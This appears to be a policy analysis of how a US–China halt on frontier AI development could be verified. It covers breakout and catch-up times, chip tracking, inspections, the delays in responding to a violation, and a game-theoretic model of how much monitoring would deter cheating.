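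A sudden change in access could help tell them apart. If American developers blocked distillation and Chinese progress slowed sharply, that would be evidence of heavy dependence on diffusion. The restrictions of autumn 2026 are a poor test because Chinese companies lost access to rented chips at about the same time, so either change could explain a wider gap.

If diffusion is weaker than Gan assumes, the estimated warning should usually be shorter. China has stayed within months of the frontier, so if it copied less, it must have done more of the work itself, and it could continue that work after the leader halted. But a policy that reduces diffusion lengthens the warning, because it slows the follower without improving its research. In Gan's full model, halving the diffusion rate lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9.

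### How much research depends on chips

Gan assumes the square-root rule rather than estimating it from data. The table shows the catch-up time for a six-month lag without diffusion, recalculated with two alternatives to the square root's exponent of 0.5.

| Exponent | Chips needed to double research speed | Equal computing power | 10% of the leader's | 1% of the leader's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 16 times as many | 5.1 months | 8.6 months | 14.1 months |
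| 0.5 (Gan) | 4 times as many | 4.4 months | 11.3 months | 23.7 months |
| 1 | Twice as many | 3.5 months | 15.5 months | 34.0 months |

The choice of exponent hardly matters when the projects are equal in size, but for a small covert project it changes the answer by more than a factor of two. If good ideas matter more than large experiments, the exponent is low, and a small team in a hidden data center is more dangerous than Gan's figures suggest.

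China's record offers a little evidence for a low exponent. Chan notes that Alibaba plans to invest just over $53 billion in AI over three years, while four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. Chinese developers have responded with more efficient designs, such as models that use only some of their parameters for each piece of text, and have stayed within months of the frontier. But they also had smuggled and rented chips, and American models to learn from, so efficiency explains only part of how they stayed close.

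The rule is least reliable for very small projects. It assumes that research slows smoothly as the number of chips falls, but a real project needs enough chips to finish a large training run in a reasonable time. A thousand H100s would need about 40 years for a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A project of that size could match the leader only by finding a way to train with much less compute, or by improving a model that someone else had already trained.

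### Stolen weights

Gan's model does not include theft. If a spy copied the leader's best weights, the catch-up time would fall to zero. Stealing an older model would have a smaller effect. If the stolen model took the follower halfway to the leader's level, the simple formula would still give 8.2 months of warning.

The theft might also happen before the halt. A government that had secretly obtained the leader's best model would not release it, so benchmarks would still show a gap of several months that no longer existed. Estimators should give one warning time that assumes the weights are secure and another that assumes they are not, rather than averaging the two. If the chance of theft were 50%, averaging zero months with theft and 12 months without it would give six, a warning time that the leader would get in neither case.

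Theft matters much less when the follower is aiming for a higher level of capability. In Gan's main example, a follower that steals nothing reaches the top of the capability scale after about 48 months. Extending Gan's equations to a follower that steals the leader's weights on the first day reduces this only to about 47 months. The stolen model lets the follower skip the early research, but its growing stock of chips would soon have made that research quick anyway. It must still do the rest alone, at a fraction of the leader's pace.

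## Subtracting the time needed to detect and respond

The time a government needs to detect and answer a violation comes out of the breakout time, so an agreement has to pass this test:

detection delay + implementation delay < breakout time

The table gives one possible schedule, with invented delays.

| Step | Time taken | Months since the violation began |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors or spies get a first signal | 3 months | 3 |
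| Specialists check it and inspectors ask to visit | 1 month | 4 |
| The government accepts the finding | 1 month | 5 |
| The government chooses a response and it takes effect | 2 months | 7 |

In Gan's main example the follower needs 12 months to catch up, so this response takes effect five months before it does. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would need only 4.4 months, so the same response would come 2.6 months too late. The response window would be 2.4 months and would close before the first signal arrived. The government would have to shorten the whole schedule by more than a third for the response to take effect in time.

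Even in a case that passes the test, the leader can lose much of its lead. By the simple formula for diffusion, the follower in the 12-month case will have closed about three-quarters of the gap by month 7.

Detection also depends on luck, so assuming a fixed detection date is a simplification. Gan instead assumes that the chance of detection is the same each month. If detection takes five months on average and the response takes two, the chance of detecting a violation early enough to respond is 86% with a 12-month breakout time and 38% with a 4.4-month one. Some violators may therefore be caught in time even when the average detection time plus the response time exceeds the breakout time, and some will be missed even when the total is shorter.

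A halt with a fixed end date has a further safeguard that an indefinite halt lacks. If the follower starts cheating in month 32 of a 36-month halt, the leader will resume training four months later even if it suspects nothing.

### Where the first signal might come from

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, divides the problem into checking what the declared data centers are doing and making sure that nobody is hiding others. The methods that work fastest at declared sites are mostly useless for finding hidden ones. The delays in the table are rough judgements, because nobody has yet run such a verification system between rival states.

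| Source of evidence | What it covers | Plausible delay before a first signal |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registers and stock counts | Chips that leave declared sites | Days with cameras; otherwise weeks to a year |
| Devices in or attached to the chips | Activity at declared sites | Minutes to days |
| Auditors inside companies | Activity at declared sites | Days to weeks |
| Satellites and electricity records | Large hidden sites | Before training starts, if they spot construction; otherwise months or never |
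| Whistleblowers and interviews | Declared and hidden sites | Weeks to years |
| Espionage | Declared and hidden sites | Weeks to years |

To create a register, inspectors count the chips in each declared data center and install cameras to make sure none leave. A missing chip goes unnoticed for six months on average if they recount yearly, and for about two weeks if they recount monthly. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips from the factory instead of relying on searches for secret data centers. Few companies make the chips, whereas a state could spread a training run over many small, ordinary-looking buildings. A register cannot detect chips hidden before the first count.

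Devices in or attached to the chips could report violations much sooner. Some chips could prove roughly where they are by how quickly they respond to servers in known places. Other devices would copy the data passing between chips, so that an inspector could pick a few records at random, rerun the computation and check whether it matches what the operator declared. Power meters are a weaker check. Scher and Thiergart doubt that inspectors could tell training from permitted work by power use alone if a government were trying to disguise the training.

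Human auditors could do much of this work without new devices. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) proposes "whole-lab inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's AI companies. They would have read-only access to messages, code and records of chip activity, and could question employees. A large training run involves many people and leaves records in several systems, so auditors with this access could plausibly notice one within days.

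The drawback is that auditors from the follower's country would see how the leader's models work. If this doubled the rate of diffusion, the catch-up time under the simple formula would fall from 12 months to 8.2. Inspections would then have to shorten the detection delay by almost four months to offset the lost warning time. Choussat and Khoja reply that states can already steal most of these secrets, so inspection would change little. This is plausible for general methods, which employees take with them when they change jobs, but less so for details that a company still protects.

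Construction takes months, so satellites and electricity records can reveal a hidden site before training begins there. In the best case, this makes the detection delay negative. But a violator that installs 10,000 chips in an existing factory has little to build outdoors and can plausibly explain the electricity use. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement to stronger methods.

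Finding such a site would probably depend on someone reporting it. Suppose, for illustration, each person who knows about a secret project has a 0.5% chance of reporting it in any given year. With 500 people involved, the first report would come after about five months on average, while with 100 it would take two years. A state can therefore lengthen the delay by keeping the project small, although a smaller team may also work more slowly. Threats against employees' families would lower the reporting rate, and offers of asylum and money would raise it.

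Inspectors can also visit suspicious places at short notice. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* proposes such visits, including random ones, to find training spread over many small sites. A violator can disguise the traffic between the sites, but inspecting one may produce evidence that leads to the rest. MIRI considers it highly unlikely that an operation could stay secret if all the methods it proposes were used together, though nobody has tested that judgement against a government.

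### What is ready now

The studies agree more about readiness than their conclusions suggest. Choussat and Khoja say that a slowdown needs no new technology, while Scher and Thiergart say that most of the methods they reviewed need years of research. Both describe the same trade-off, in which physical access can substitute for devices that do not exist yet. A government that lets foreign inspectors walk through its data centers could start almost immediately, but one that insists on keeping its code and models secret would have to wait for those devices.

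Baker and colleagues reach a similar conclusion after reviewing the literature and interviewing 18 experts. They expect whistleblower programmes, interviews and espionage to need relatively little preparation, though nobody knows how well they would work. The three technical approaches (security features in the chips, devices that copy network data, and sensors that measure quantities such as power) will probably remain possible to evade until researchers solve several open problems.

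Some technical work could move faster. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version of a secure add-on processor in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. They also favor restricting the connections between groups of chips. The chips in a group of 128 might communicate freely with each other but have a link to the outside that is fast enough for text and too slow for training. A violator would have to rewire the data center before training a large model there, and cameras could detect the rewiring.

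Research since then has mostly produced designs. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* (2026) proposes an architecture that its author hopes critics will improve on paper before anyone attacks it in a laboratory. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), from Oxford, addresses whether a known cluster ran undeclared work, but not which work should be legal. IFP, a Washington think tank, wrote in 2026 that none of the technologies was mature and that, even by some optimistic counts, barely 50 people worldwide were working on them.

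The most ambitious claim, reported in *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), is that Plan A would track 98.5% of AI chips through audited sites. Other descriptions of the plan put the share at about 99%. In support, the Plan A team estimates that a well-run Chinese effort, begun a year before the deal, could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power (an 80% confidence range) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The estimate assumes that the United States carries out its side of the plan competently.

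Even a small percentage of the world's AI chips can be a lot of chips. The world had about 20 million H100-equivalents in early 2026, and 1.5% of that is 300,000, enough for three clusters that could each finish a frontier training run in 145 days. The scenario assumes about 200 million by the start of 2029, when 1.5% would be 3 million.

Nobody has checked the coverage estimate by auditing the world's chips, so the closest real-world evidence comes from smuggling. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) found evidence, in indictments and press investigations, that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents had gone missing or reached China illegally by the end of 2025. Its median estimate of the true total is 660,000, about 3.3% of the world's stock, which is more than twice Plan A's estimate of the share it would miss.

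This comparison is somewhat unfair to Plan A. The smugglers evaded export controls, which did not place inspectors inside Chinese data centers or require the Chinese government to help. Under a treaty, both governments could demand sales records and search their own territory. But the smuggled chips would be among the hardest to find, since their owners already have a reason to hide them.

The supporting systems are also behind schedule. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, points out that Plan A's own assessment rates core work on physical inspection and large-scale monitoring as not started or not on track. The 98.5% is best read as a target that governments might reach if their efforts succeed. Estimates made today should use a lower figure, and 96 or 97% would be consistent with the record on smuggling.

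### From a signal to an accepted finding

A warning sign rarely proves a violation, so inspectors need time to investigate it. Suppose they monitor 1,000 declared sites with a monthly check that wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones. They will get about ten false alarms a month. If one site is cheating and the check catches it, only about one flag in 11 is genuine. Inspectors who can investigate only five sites a month will fall further behind every month, and the real violation may wait behind false alarms.

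Making the check less sensitive would reduce the false alarms but give violators more time. A better solution is to require two kinds of evidence. If a second, independent check also has a 1% error rate, both will wrongly flag the same honest site only about once a year across all 1,000 sites. This is a strong argument for the separate layers that Baker and colleagues recommend, as long as the errors are independent. A power failure that disturbs both sensors at once could make both checks flag an honest site.

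False alarms also weaken deterrence. In the LessWrong discussion of *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute*, a commenter notes that one detection is enough to deter cheating only if flagged sites are reliably sites where cheating is happening. Otherwise, an accused government can say that the flag on its site is another false alarm, and outsiders can't easily tell whether that is true.

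The accused government can also dispute the evidence, for example by blaming a faulty sensor, claiming that the chips were doing permitted work, or accusing the inspectors of spying. Evidence from espionage is particularly hard to use because sharing it may expose the source, and third parties can't easily verify it. Friedman argues that Plan A is not really "trustless", since governments would still have to trust the standards of evidence and the bodies that settle disputes.

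Treaty drafters can shorten these disputes by making it a violation to refuse inspectors access. Inspectors would then not have to prove that a building they were kept out of contains a secret cluster. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear agreements allow a similar presumption. Such a rule settles only the factual question, however. Other governments know that inspectors have been unable to check Iran's highly enriched uranium for well over a year, but they still have to decide what to do.

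Leaders may be slow to conclude that the other side is cheating, because announcing it may mean ending an agreement that voters and allies support and risking a confrontation. Asking for another inspection is easier. Governments could limit this delay by agreeing in advance what evidence would be sufficient and how long each stage may take.

Gan recounts that a 1989 US government assessment of START, a treaty to reduce American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons, separated three tasks: collecting information, judging the strategic significance of any cheating, and having countermeasures ready in time. The judgement of significance is easy to leave out of an AI agreement, but it determines how much evidence a government should wait for.

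A hidden site with 1,000 H100s would break the draft treaty's rules, but it would need 40 years to complete a frontier training run, so the other side could spend months on inspections without much risk. A site with 100,000 H100s would need only 145 days, and waiting two months for better evidence would use up 40% of that time. A government should therefore be willing to act on weaker evidence when the suspected site is larger.

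Judging whether a violation is significant is harder for AI than it was for missiles. In 1989 the United States and the Soviet Union each had thousands of warheads, so a few hidden ones would not have changed the balance. A small hidden cluster might become important if its researchers found a much more efficient way to train, and inspectors could not detect that improvement by counting chips from outside.

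### What each response achieves

The responses differ in how fast they work, what a government must know before using them, and how much of the original situation they restore.

| Response | Time to take effect | Evidence needed | Result if it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resuming one's own training | Days to weeks with intact clusters | Proof that the other side is cheating | A race, with whatever lead is left |
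| Sanctions and chip cut-offs | Months or longer | Proof that the other side is cheating | A slower violator that keeps the chips it has |
| Switching off declared data centers remotely | Minutes to days, if the switches work | A finding that activates the agreed procedure | The halt resumes at those sites |
| Sabotage or attack on a hidden site | Days to months | The site's location | The violator stops, at the risk of war |

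Resuming training is the simplest response because a government can do it on its own territory, but it also restores the least. In Gan's illustrative scoring, each side gets 2.5 if both keep the halt, 1.0 if they race, and 0.6 if it waits while its rival advances. Restarting therefore puts both countries in the race the agreement was meant to prevent, and the leader gains 0.4, about a fifth of what it lost when the other side cheated.

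A government that fears the race enough may not restart development at all. When Gan replaces the illustrative risks with those from the model's own scenario, a race from the first day carries an 80% chance of catastrophe, and the leader prefers to keep waiting. The follower could foresee this, so the leader's threat to restart would not deter it.

A response that stops the violator can also work later than one that restarts a race. In the 12-month case, an attack that disables the follower's hidden site succeeds even in month 11, because the follower has not yet caught up, whereas a restart that month leaves the leader with almost no lead. To start the race with at least half of its original lead, the leader has to restart within 3.8 months, when the follower has covered half the gap. The seven-month schedule is therefore fast enough for an attack but too slow for this kind of restart.

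How much this matters depends on the follower's strength. In Gan's main example, the leader would soon pull away again because the follower's own research is much slower. A follower with equal computing power and no need to copy would stay close, and the leader would not regain the months it lost.

Stopping the violator requires less warning than restarting one's own AI development, but better intelligence. A government can justify a restart if it knows only that the other side is training somewhere, but to disable the training it has to find the site, or most of the sites if there are several. That search could use up much of the time gained by not having to restart. Attacking a nuclear-armed country's territory is also far more dangerous than restarting, and a government might hesitate for months before doing it.

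Some proposals try to make stopping the violator less dangerous. Plan A proposes fitting new data centers with switches that the rival controls, or building them in third countries, where the rival could destroy them without attacking the owner's territory. Choussat and Khoja mention cyberattacks that corrupt training data or damage chips, as the Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iranian centrifuges. The switches would be installed only in declared data centers, while a cyberattack could also reach a hidden one if the attacker found a way into its network.

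Chip cut-offs fall somewhere in between, and their value depends on the size of the hidden project. The table extends Gan's formula to a follower that starts six months behind and gets no help from diffusion. The follower doubles its hidden computing power every six months until a cut-off in month 7 stops it from adding more.

| Hidden computing power at the start, relative to the leader's | Catch-up time without a cut-off | Catch-up time with a cut-off in month 7 |
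|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11.3 months | 11.9 months |
| 1% | 23.7 months | 35.1 months |

The cut-off delays the larger project, which already has most of the chips it needs, by less than a month, and the smaller one by almost a year. Sanctions are therefore a reasonable first response to a small violation but would come too late for a big one.

All of this assumes the follower cheats. If the leader cheats, the follower is already behind, and resuming its own training would at best make it fall further behind more slowly. It would have to stop the leader or cut off the leader's supplies. Choussat and Khoja think either country could do serious damage to the chip supply chain through export controls or sabotage. A follower without such options has little reason to find a halt reassuring, however good its inspectors are.

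### Can instant checks make a short breakout time safe?

Supporters of technical monitoring argue that governments should worry less about breakout time because devices in the data centers could detect a violation almost immediately. Suppose a declared cluster of 100,000 H100s begins an illegal frontier run. If the devices report it within a day and the other side can stop it within two weeks, the run will be only about a tenth complete, so a breakout time of a few months would leave a comfortable margin.

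The devices might even prevent the violation. The secure add-on processors that Scher and Thiergart describe could control which other chips each AI chip can communicate with, and an enclosure could destroy the chip if someone tampered with it. This would matter for low training limits, because a cluster of 100,000 chips passes 10^24 FLOP in seven hours. No government could respond that quickly, but an automatic lock could. Baker and colleagues advise caution with devices that both monitor and enforce, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

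The main objection is that these devices cover only declared chips. IFP thinks a country can use technical verification only if it has high confidence that the other side has no large unreported data centers, and expects intelligence agencies to provide that confidence. Inspectors inside companies have the same limitation. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that they would not see a classified site. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) accept that small numbers of unregistered chips would escape the system, but think it could still govern the most powerful models.

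The objection is correct, but instant checks are still valuable because they limit a violator to two options. The violator can expel the inspectors and use all its chips, but the other side would then know at once. Even a rival with as many chips as the leader would need 4.4 months to catch up, so a two-month response would arrive in time. Alternatively, the violator can use only its hidden chips, which takes longer.

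By Gan's rule, a hidden project that starts six months behind, copies nothing and adds no chips would need about 52% of the leader's research computing power to beat the seven-month schedule. If the leader is the United States as a whole, with half of its 14.4 million H100-equivalents devoted to research, the project would need about 3.8 million, more than China's entire stock in early 2026. If the leader is a single company with a tenth of the American total, the project would need about 380,000, less than Epoch AI's median estimate for chips smuggled into China.

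Hiding 380,000 chips would still be difficult. Scher and colleagues consider sites of more than about 100,000 chips hard to conceal, so the violator would need at least four sites. But the number is small enough that a government could not rule out a hidden stock of that size from chip records alone. The estimate is also for a violator that does all the research itself and has not stolen the leader's weights.

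## Setting the margin each government would demand

Before joining a halt, a government that cannot rule out a large hidden stock of chips has to decide how much warning of a breakout it would insist on. The leader and the follower would answer differently. The leader fears losing its advantage for nothing if it pauses while the follower secretly catches up. The follower fears that the leader, which has less work left, will break out and finish before anyone can stop it.

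### What American writers ask for

Some American skeptics think no margin would be enough. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that China favours AI treaties because it intends to cheat. In their view, American law would force American companies to comply, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies did not. They add that a lagging country gains when everyone else slows down. They call verification "almost impossible" against such an adversary, and want the United States to move as fast as it can while denying China chips, tools and talent.

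Their best evidence is that other governments knew Germany was breaking the Versailles Treaty and did nothing. No breakout time is long enough for a government that will not respond. Their case against verification is weaker, because they say inspectors cannot check computing power, but their own policy requires governments to track the same chips. And if a follower kept to a halt, its gap with the leader would stay the same.

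The AI policy writer Dean Ball, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *A bilateral AI pause?* (2026), asks what measurable condition would end a US–China pause, who would decide that the two countries had met it, and what would happen if only one of them thought so. Without answers, the leading country can't know how long its margin has to last. Ball also asks whether the United States would need capital controls to stop its investors from funding chip factories and AI laboratories in third countries.

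Anthropic wants the United States and its allies to lead by 12 to 24 months, which it argues tighter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation could secure. It also argues that talks with China about AI safety go best when the lead is large, and it expects companies in a close race to release models sooner and with fewer precautions. The company was not proposing a halt, and its figure is for the lead itself, not for warning time. Under Gan's formula for a follower that copies nothing, a lead of 12 to 24 months gives 15 to 19 months of warning if the follower has a seventh of the leader's computing power, and seven to ten months if it has as much as the leader.

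Other Americans would give up part of the lead without waiting for a treaty. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes that Washington cap the risk American AI companies may take at the lowest level that still keeps them ahead of China. Washington would tighten the cap if China regulated too and relax it if China sped up. In the group's illustrative example, the cap cuts the chance of an AI takeover from 75% to about 40%. A supporter of Plan A warns in *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* that an ineffective pause can use up a country's lead and leave the world with more chips for a faster, more dangerous race later. The writer still thinks a simple slowdown is probably better than nothing.

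MIRI considers superintelligence dangerous whoever builds it, so its treaty needs to allow enough time to find and stop a project, by force if necessary, but doesn't need to preserve anyone's lead. Scher and colleagues believe the treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but concede that advances in AI could weaken it and that the political will does not exist. *AI breakout time* takes the opposite view to Dodge and Hochberg on trust. It describes Iran as a much more difficult and less trustworthy partner than China, yet Iran still signed a deal built around a one-year margin.

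### What the follower fears

Chinese academics are suspicious too, but of the leader. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), by researchers at its AI governance centre, examines Anthropic's call in June 2026 for leading laboratories to slow down together. The researchers note that the call came three days after Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. They also cite an American industry analyst, Holger Mueller, who suspects that the company may want to freeze the competition while it is ahead. A follower state could object to a halt on the same grounds, since a halt would preserve the leader's advantage for as long as it lasted.

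The researchers also note that eight American technology firms agreed in May to put their AI on the US military's classified networks. Chinese inspectors would probably not get access to those networks, so Beijing would have its own reason to worry about hidden sites. Dodge and Hochberg assume that American law would prevent American cheating. Fudan's researchers see leading American companies working closely with the military and intelligence agencies, and conclude that no state is inclined to restrict its own capabilities.

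A follower that thinks it has too little warning may do more than refuse to sign. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that neither the United States nor China would let the other reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) first without responding. AGI means AI that matches people at most mental tasks. If Beijing believed that American companies were close, it might act against Taiwan, which makes their chips. This is speculation about Beijing by an American policy critic, written in 2025.

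Neither work specifies how many months of warning China would want, but Gan's model offers a way to estimate this by working out when a government would gain from cheating.

### The agreement as a game

Gan models a halt as a game between two governments. They first agree how closely to monitor each other, and each pays its share. Each then chooses, without seeing the other's choice, whether to pause or to advance in secret. If only one advances and the other finds out in time, the other restarts and the two race.

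A government's payoff depends on the chance of a catastrophe, how much control over the future it expects to have, and its costs. Gan assigns a value of 1 to survival and 4 to full control, and assumes the sides split control equally unless one breaks out without a response.

| Outcome for a government | Chance of catastrophe | Share of control | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It breaks out and the rival does not respond | 20% | All | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
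| Both pause | 10% | Half | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Both race | 40% | Half | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while the rival advances | 20% | None | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Without monitoring, the governments face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by advancing, whatever the other does. Advancing yields 3.2 rather than 2.5 if the rival pauses, and 1.0 rather than 0.6 if the rival advances. Both therefore advance and get 1.0, although each would get 2.5 if both paused.

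Under monitoring, a government that cheats and succeeds gets 3.2 instead of the 2.5 it would get by cooperating, a gain of 0.7. If its rival catches it in time, it ends up in a race worth 1.0, a loss of 1.5. Cheating is therefore better than cooperating only if its chance of success is above 1.5 ÷ (0.7 + 1.5), or 68%, so a 32% chance of being caught in time is enough to deter it.

The chance of detection depends on the monitoring intensity m, the average number of findings a month that monitoring would produce while a violation was going on, and on the response window w:

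chance of detection in time = 1 − e^(−mw)

Setting this to at least 32% and solving for m gives

m ≥ ξ / w, where ξ = ln[(breakout − race) / (cooperation − race)] = ln(2.2 / 1.5) = 0.383

The symbol ξ (xi) stands for how tempting a breakout is. With a 12-month window, the governments need 0.383 ÷ 12 = 0.032 findings a month. At that rate, inspectors would take 31 months on average to find a violation, but they would still find 32% of violations within the first 12 months. Halving the window would double the required rate.

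Monitoring also costs money, and neither government will pay more for it than it gains from the halt. Cooperation is worth 1.5 more than a race. Gan sets the cost for each country at 27 times m, so the most either will pay for is 1.5 ÷ 27 = 0.056 findings a month, or one every 18 months. The critical window is the point at which the monitoring needed to deter a violation costs exactly this much:

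0.383 ÷ 0.0556 = 6.89 months

If the window is shorter than the critical window, at least one government would rather race than pay. The critical window does not include the implementation delay, so if a response takes two months, the breakout time must be at least 8.89 months.

A longer window makes a halt possible but does not guarantee one. If each government expects the other to cheat, the best choice for both is still to advance, so they race despite having signed the agreement.

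### How much depends on the price of monitoring

The critical window of 6.89 months is less precise than it looks, because no evidence supports several of the numbers behind it. Gan says this about the values of survival and control, and the price of monitoring is equally uncertain. Halving that price halves the window to 3.45 months, and doubling it gives 13.8 months.

The price of 27 also makes good monitoring too expensive. Finding a violation within five months on average takes 0.2 findings a month, which would cost each government 5.4, more than twice the entire value of cooperation. Both governments would pay for this only if the price fell to 7.5, and the critical window would then be under two months. Anyone who believes inspectors could usually find a hidden site within half a year at an acceptable cost should therefore think that 6.89 months is too long.

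The estimated cost of monitoring could also be too low, because Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of papers by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), Vaynman and Volpe place AI in an arms control "dead zone". Its military and civilian uses look so alike that inspectors could tell them apart only by intruding on military and commercial secrets. A government that valued those secrets highly would choose less monitoring and so need a longer window.

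### Why a government might reject a 32% chance of detection

When monitoring is just enough to deter cheating, a violation still has a 68% chance of success. This does not matter in the game, because a government with these payoffs has nothing to gain by cheating. But a real government cannot be sure of its rival's payoffs. Beijing might see less danger in a race than Gan assumes, or value control more highly.

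At the critical window of 6.89 months, monitoring uses up everything the leader gains from cooperating, so even a small chance that the follower will cheat anyway makes refusing the better choice. A 12-month window needs less monitoring and leaves each government with a payoff of 1.64. On Gan's numbers, the leader would then join even if it thought there was a one-in-three chance that the follower would cheat. The 6.89 months are therefore a minimum for a government that is certain its rival won't cheat.

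A more cautious government could set a limit on the chance that a violation succeeds. If the limit is β (beta), the monitoring needed is

m ≥ ln(1/β) / w

Keeping the chance below 10% with a 12-month window requires 0.19 findings a month, which would cost each government more than three times what it gains from the halt. The table shows the best result governments could achieve if they spent their entire gain on monitoring.

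| Response window | Chance that a violation succeeds, at Gan's price | At half the price |
|---|---|---|
| 6.89 months | 68% | 46% |
| 12 months | 51% | 26% |
| 24 months | 26% | 7% |
| 36 months | 14% | 2% |

With Gan's figure, even a one-year window would give a government no more than a 50% chance of stopping a violation. To stop three violations in four, it would need a window of about two years.

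### The smallest lead at which a halt could start

The catch-up formula for a follower that gets no help from diffusion converts the critical window into a minimum lead. Gan calculates this lead for three followers, assuming the leader can respond at once. The table adds a follower with a seventh of the leader's computing power, roughly China's position by Epoch AI's count, and a column for a response that takes two months.

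| Follower's computing power, relative to the leader's | Minimum lead with an immediate response | Minimum lead with a two-month response |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 11.6 months | 19.3 months |
| Half | 7.3 months | 11.1 months |
| A quarter | 4.9 months | 7.1 months |
| A seventh | 3.5 months | 5.1 months |

An advantage in chips can make up for a short lead. No lead in the measured range of four to nine months would be enough against a follower with equal computing power, but just over five months would be enough against a follower with a seventh of the leader's computing power, even with a two-month response. If chip exports raised the follower's computing power from a quarter to half of the leader's, the leader would need a lead of 7.3 months instead of 4.9, even if neither side's models had changed.

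For the United States and China, the required 5.1 months falls inside the range of measured leads. Benchmarks can't distinguish a four-month lead from a six-month one, so they can't show whether a halt could start today. Diffusion improves the leader's outlook because it fades as the gap closes. In Gan's variations, a six-month lead exceeds the critical window if diffusion supplies at least 41% of the follower's progress and the leader can respond at once.

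These minimum leads apply to a follower that uses all its chips. A small hidden project would take longer to catch up, so a shorter lead would be enough against it.

### When neither side is clearly ahead

If the two states are equally capable when the halt begins, any secret advance puts the violator ahead. If any lead were enough to win, no amount of monitoring could deter a breakout. The margin each government would demand therefore depends on how large a lead must be to be decisive.

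When neither government is ahead, the response window starts out as long as the smallest decisive lead, measured in months of full-speed progress. A halt can therefore begin only if that lead is at least 6.89 months. The governments can agree on a halt if both think dominating the other would take a nine-month lead, but not if both think six months would be enough.

James Fearon, a contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, gives reasons to think a decisive lead would have to be very large. He argues that AGI would not let a country destroy a rival's nuclear forces in one strike or block every missile fired in response. The attacker could not test such a plan under realistic conditions, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably, or keep its systems off any network. Even a country with a huge economic and military advantage could not safely invade a nuclear-armed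 rival.

A government with a shorter lead could still do serious harm. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese laboratory had been first to build a model like Mythos Preview, which finds and combines software flaws on its own, China's government could have used it to break further into critical American infrastructure. Anthropic also expects militaries to start using new AI abilities within weeks. But Gan's breakout payoff assumes full control of the rival, which is more than access to its infrastructure.

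Fearon's argument is the more convincing on whether a nuclear-armed state would survive. But a government sets its margin according to what it believes, and Karl Mueller warns in the same collection that leaders who fear a disarming strike may attack first, even if such a strike is technically impossible. A shared assessment of what a six-month lead could achieve might therefore help a halt between equals as much as better inspections would.

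### How the expected winner of a race affects the margin

The analysis so far assumes that both governments expect an equal share of control if they race. The leader would probably expect more because of its head start. The next table shows how the follower's temptation changes as the leader's expected share grows.

| Leader's share of control | Chance of detection needed to deter the follower | Critical window |
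|---|---|---|
| 50% | 32% | 6.89 months |
| 55% | 38% | 8.94 months |
| 60% | 43% | 11.15 months |

A follower with a smaller share gains less by cooperating, but a successful breakout would still give it everything, so it is more tempted to cheat and less willing to pay for monitoring. At 60%, the critical window is almost as long as the 12-month catch-up time in Gan's main example, which leaves less than a month for a response.

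This complicates Anthropic's case for negotiating from a large lead. A larger lead gives more warning, but if it also makes the leader the likely winner of a race, the leader needs more warning. Gan does not model the link between the two, so it is unclear which effect would be stronger.

In these figures, the halt gives the follower the same small share as a race would. The leader could offer more, such as an equal vote on when development resumes. Suppose the follower expects 40% of control in a race but the agreement gives it half. If Gan's payoffs are extended to this case, the critical window for deterring the follower falls from 11.15 months to 7.2. But the leader would be giving something up, so it would be more tempted to cheat. To deter the leader, the follower would need a response window of 9.5 months.

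### Does it matter if the follower overtakes?

The strongest objection to the critical window is Gan's own result that a follower can overtake the frozen leader during a 36-month halt and still lose the race afterward. If the goal is to finish first, the follower gains little by breaking the agreement.

The follower would then be much less tempted to cheat than it is in the game. With Gan's values, an unanswered breakout is worth 3.2 times the share of control it brings. Cooperation is worth 2.5, so cheating is attractive only if the follower expects to end up with more than 78% of control. A follower that expected to lose the later race would have no reason to expect such a large share. So the leader could accept a margin well below 6.89 months, or ignore the follower's breakout time altogether.

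The objection is convincing for the follower in the main example, whose own research runs at 13% of the leader's pace. It is weaker for a follower with nearly as many chips as the leader, because the leader would find it hard to overtake that follower again. It also depends on a scheduled restart, which an indefinite halt does not have. And it fails if the follower can use a temporary lead, for example to launch cyberattacks.

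The objection does not reassure the follower, because a leader that breaks out is already ahead and would probably finish first. In the main example, Gan assumes that the follower would have 12 months to respond. In a variation that calculates this time, the follower has 18 months at the start of the halt if the leader's breakout is decisive only once it reaches the top of the capability scale. If finishing first is what matters, China has more reason than the United States to demand a long margin, although American writers worry mostly about Chinese cheating.

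### Comparing the figures in circulation

The figures that appear in discussions of a halt measure different things, so a longer one is not necessarily more cautious.

| Figure | Source | What it measures | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | Iran deal | Time to make enough uranium for one bomb | Violations at declared sites, and a year is enough for sanctions or force |
| 2 to 3 years | *AI breakout time* | Time from the permitted level to dangerous AI | The estimate may be three times too long, and a true year is enough |
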